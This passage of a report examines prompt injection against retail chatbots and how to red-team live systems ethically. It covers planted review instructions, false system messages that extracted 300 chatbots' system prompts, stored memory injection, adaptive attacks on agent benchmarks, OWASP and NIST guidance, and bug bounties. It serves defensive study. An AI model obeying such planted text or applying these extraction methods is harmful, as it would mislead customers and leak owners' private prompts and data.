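In the coding tests, the classifiers meant to prevent misuse apparently made injection easier. Under the stronger attack, they sent about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8, which must have failed on roughly nine in ten of them. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 directly and failed on none. The requests that triggered the classifiers may also have carried the most effective attacks, in which case Fable 5.1 might have failed on some of them too. On the contest benchmark, switching models made no measurable difference.

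System prompts also protect mainly against what the user types. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 60% of the time through the API without a system prompt and 94% of the time on Claude's chat website with one. Refusals of harmless requests across all policy areas rose only from 0% to 0.34%. In the bottle-shop experiment, hardened prompts stopped nearly all ordinary requests for code or the system prompt from succeeding, but they had an uneven effect on planted comments.

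Removing reviews from the knowledge base, labelling passages by source or adopting CaMeL does not protect against a visitor who types a request for a phishing email. Training is the main exception, since hierarchy training also made GPT-3.5 Turbo more resistant to jailbreaks.

### Can better models solve the problem?

In December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised limiting what a misled model can do, because prompt injection may never be completely fixed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded the same month that the problem may never be fully solved. About seven months later, The Decoder ran a headline suggesting that Claude Opus 5 might have solved it for browsers.

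The case for better training rests on a drop in failures from 11 of 14 scenarios to two between February and September 2026, assuming the comparison of computer-screen tests is fair. No security measure is perfect, and companies accept small rates of card fraud because stopping all of it would cost more than the fraud. Strict limits also remove features and cause some tasks to fail.

The other side replies that card fraudsters cannot try the same trick on every customer at once, whereas one planted text can reach everyone whose assistant reads it, and an attacker can rewrite it if it fails. In 2025, adaptive tests defeated most of a dozen published defences that had looked nearly perfect. The jump from 9% to 57% in the Fable 5.1 card is a milder example from a provider's own tests, and it means that a low rate against the attackers so far may not hold against the next one.

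Anthropic and David C disagree less in practice than the headlines suggest. Anthropic recorded zero successful attacks in the browser with auto mode on, which screens incoming text and uses a classifier that can block the model's actions. The company reasons that an attack would have to defeat both separately. It also warns that any agent able to read private data and act for the user is exposed. David C mainly differs in preferring limits enforced by ordinary software, because a classifier is itself a model that an attacker may learn to mislead.

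The evidence better supports the stricter view for actions. A rule that customer data may go only to the customer's own address holds however persuasive the review is, and no published attack success rate provides that guarantee. There is no equivalent rule for recommendations, because the shop wants its reviews to influence what the chatbot says about a bottle. The shop has to rely on moderation and the model's training, and accept that some planted reviews will sway the chatbot's recommendations.

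## How can a live chatbot be tested without harming its users?

To find out whether its protections work, the outdoor shop needs somebody to attack its chatbot. When a tester types a request for a phishing email, normally only the tester sees the reply. But if the tester posts a review ending in "[instruction to mention a rival brand]", it may change what the chatbot tells every later customer who asks about that bottle, and those customers never agreed to take part in the test.

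### What each kind of test leaves behind

Text planted during a test can remain in the shop's knowledge base afterward, and public archives such as Common Crawl may keep a copy that the shop cannot delete. The test can also add false records to the shop's systems, such as a review that changes a product's rating or a support ticket that takes up staff time. If the chatbot can send emails, a planted instruction could make it email real people.

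Typed tests have side effects too, though smaller ones. The shop pays for each reply, and the messages fill its logs. Kaya and colleagues found live chatbots that revealed email addresses and past customer-service conversations, so a tester who only types can still obtain strangers' personal data. Because a typed message can also trigger a tool, the team identified active tools from information the plugin already sent to visitors' browsers instead of asking live chatbots to describe them.

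### Safeguards and what they cost

| Safeguard | Whom or what it protects | What the tester gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Local copy of the application | Everyone on the live site | Real moderation and real customers' questions |
| Test accounts that see only each other | Other customers | Little, but only the site's operator can set it up |
| Harmless marker instead of a harmful goal | Anyone who meets the text by accident | Knowing whether the model would obey a harmful instruction |
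| Removal of planted text | Later visitors | Evidence of how long the text would have lasted |
| Limit on queries | The owner's budget and the service | Rare failures |
| Contact details and opt-outs | Owners who object | A fully random sample, if some opt out |
| Private disclosure | Users of software that still has the fault | Time |

Testing a local copy of the chatbot is the safest choice. Kaya's team set up each plugin on a local WordPress site, filled the site with product pages from popular shops, and checked the plugins for faults there.

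Using test accounts comes closest to testing stored malicious content on a live chatbot. The shop would show the planted review only to accounts its testers control. It would also let the chatbot retrieve the review from its knowledge base only in those accounts' conversations, because the chatbot could otherwise repeat it to a real customer. A chatbot's memory is easier to test this way because it usually belongs to one account. When Pulipaka's team planted false memories through the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, the tester was the only user at risk.

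The review could tell the chatbot to include a made-up word as a harmless marker. A program can easily count the word, and at worst it would puzzle a customer. But a model may follow a harmless instruction and ignore a harmful one. In Pulipaka's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved most of the false memories about preferences but few of those meant to affect actions. A marker is therefore a reasonable substitute for an instruction to recommend a rival's bottle, but a poor substitute for an instruction to steal customer data.

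### The 300 live chatbots

Kaya and colleagues chose not to plant text for ethical reasons. To find out whether live chatbots were receiving reviews, they instead asked 36 shops' chatbots about reviews that customers had already posted. But they also sent false messages to 300 live chatbots to obtain their system prompts, and the paper mentions neither consent from the sites' owners nor approval by an ethics board.

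As a precaution, the researchers included contact details in each request, and the internet address it came from led to a public page that explained the research and how to opt out. They also used temporary sessions, which left no lasting change except entries in the plugin's logs, and kept the data within the team. They chose this plugin partly because its maker rewards people who report security faults.

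The best argument for the probe is that no local copy could have shown what instructions real businesses give their chatbots. The team used the answers to choose the system prompts for its simulated bottle shop, so the laboratory results depend on them. The probe also seems to have done little damage, since most of the businesses' prompts were close to published templates, and the plugin's maker fixed the fault after the team reported it.

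However, the researchers learned that the prompts were mostly templates only by extracting them, and they note that system prompts can contain private data. The opt-out also gave the owners little protection. This plugin sends visitors' messages to its maker's servers, so the contact details probably reached the maker and not the shops. The owners' dashboards did not show the false messages either, so an owner had little chance of noticing the test or objecting to it. A plugin company can invite attacks on its own software, but it is less clear that it can consent for its customers.

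The team could have asked owners first, though those who agreed might have been unusually careful about security. It could more easily have used fewer sites. With 300 chatbots, the 56% success rate for false system messages has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. With 100, the margin would have been about 10 points, still small enough to distinguish 56% from the 1% that a plain question achieved. The larger sample gave a better picture of how owners write their prompts. On balance the probe was defensible, but testing as many as 300 sites is harder to justify.

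### When to publish

Private disclosure gives a developer time to repair a fault before attackers read about it. Kaya's team posted its paper 13 months after telling the plugin makers about the false histories. Most of the plugins still had the fault, so the paper used codes in place of their names. The team also reported a plugin that exposed its customers' OpenAI keys on more than 130 sites. The maker had only partly fixed this after a second notice.

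Waiting longer to publish might not have helped. Cline's developers removed their vulnerable bot only after the researcher went public, and their records showed signs of earlier tampering, so secrecy had not kept intruders out. But the researcher also published before Cline had correctly replaced all its keys. Setting a deadline in the first message at least gives the developer a reason to start on a fix.

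### Fresh accounts and query caps

The Stanford audit of API and web results posed fewer problems because it asked ordinary benchmark questions. Wang and colleagues opened 11 new accounts for it, five for ChatGPT and three each for Claude and Gemini. They asked every question in a new chat, so the study involved no real user's history.

They also limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours and stopped for two hours whenever they received a warning from a service to slow down. They say they did this to respect the providers' limits and to set off fewer bot detectors, though only respecting the limits protects anyone else.

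The audit's 1,458 questions, asked five times on each of seven systems, come to about 51,000 web queries. If one cap covered all the accounts, the queries would take six weeks without a break. The collection actually ran from 6 March to 24 May 2026.

### What OWASP and NIST recommend

OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used security guidance, ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks to language-model applications (LLM01:2025). The entry recommends regular penetration tests and simulated breaches that treat the model as an untrusted user. The shop's tester can do part of this without planting any text, by assuming that a review has already manipulated the model, sending the email tool a request with the wrong address, and checking that the software rejects it.

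According to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, OWASP released version 1.0 of its AI Testing Guide in November 2025. The guide has separate tests for direct injection, indirect injection, disclosure of the system prompt and the limits on an agent's actions, so a shop that follows it has to test more than the chat box. In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its risk ranking, which keeps prompt injection in first place. The security company Invicti (2026) reports that the entry now also covers injections that persist in memory. A test for those has to check that the planted text is gone.

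The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published advice on testing agents against planted instructions in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes experiments with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo's simulated services. Because no real users or data were involved, the testers could try attacks that would be indefensible on a live service, such as sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger or phishing everyone the user was due to meet.

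CAISI recommends adaptive tests. Its staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of the tasks in the simulated office and tested them on other tasks there. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated services, which suggests that an attacker needs little knowledge of the application. These results are not evidence about live products, which may have extra filters.

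CAISI also advises reporting each attacker goal separately and repeating every attack. Across five goals, the average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. Repetition is easy in a simulation, but on a live chatbot, 25 attempts at each of five goals would mean sending 125 messages. Kaya's team limited itself to five questions per shop when it checked for reviews.

Contests can at least secure developers' consent to attacks on their models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes CAISI's part in analysing Gray Swan's contest on 13 models, which several AI companies supported. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among those that helped to design it (Dziemian, 2026). The participants attacked real models in invented situations, so no customer's inbox was at risk.

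### What OpenAI's bounty programmes cover

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay for reports of faults. OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. It covers planted text that hijacks a user's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack has to work at least 50% of the time to qualify.

That threshold presumably keeps OpenAI's staff from pursuing reports they cannot reproduce, but it is poorly suited to stored injection. Planted text that works in one conversation in ten would not meet the threshold, even if thousands of people's assistants read it.

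OpenAI's public programme excludes jailbreaks, such as one that only produces rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. OpenAI pays for some serious jailbreaks through private programmes with narrow rules. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications from 23 April to 22 June. It covered one model in one product, Codex Desktop, and offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get answers to five set questions about biological risks. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, though still private, and doubled the reward.

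A bounty also differs from a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take action against researchers who follow stated rules. A company that leaves jailbreaks out of its reward scheme does not necessarily forbid them, but it may still act against testers who try them. Deng's team lost accounts on Ernie after repeated failed jailbreak attempts.

Anyone who wants to test the outdoor shop's chatbot, for example by planting a review, needs the shop's permission. OpenAI's public programme does not give that permission, because it covers OpenAI's own products and the shop's chatbot only uses an OpenAI model. Even within the programme, researchers who test an agent's connections to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections, must follow those services' terms.

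### What researchers cannot find out

The most realistic test of stored injection would be to post a review containing instructions on a stranger's shop, leave it there, and ask the chatbot about the product as an ordinary customer. This is also the hardest test to justify, so Kaya's team could show that 13 shops' chatbots were reading reviews, but not how many would follow instructions in one. Zhang's team, which studied planted comments, could only count how often commercial research tools cited user-generated content.

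One team posted invented concepts on real sites and found that four AI search tools repeated one of them within a week. A simulation could not have shown this, but the posts also exposed the public to false information that any reader might have come across and believed.

The shop's owner can test under much more realistic conditions than an outsider. Using test accounts and a made-up word as the marker, the owner can let the real crawler collect the review and the real search retrieve it. The testers can reuse past customers' questions, with personal details removed, and can choose not to tell the moderators about the test to see whether they catch the review. Afterwards, the owner deletes the review and asks the chatbot about the bottle again.

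A shop that ran this test would learn only about its own chatbot. Researchers could estimate how common the problem is if many shops ran the same test and published what they found, but the shops with the worst results would have the least reason to publish.
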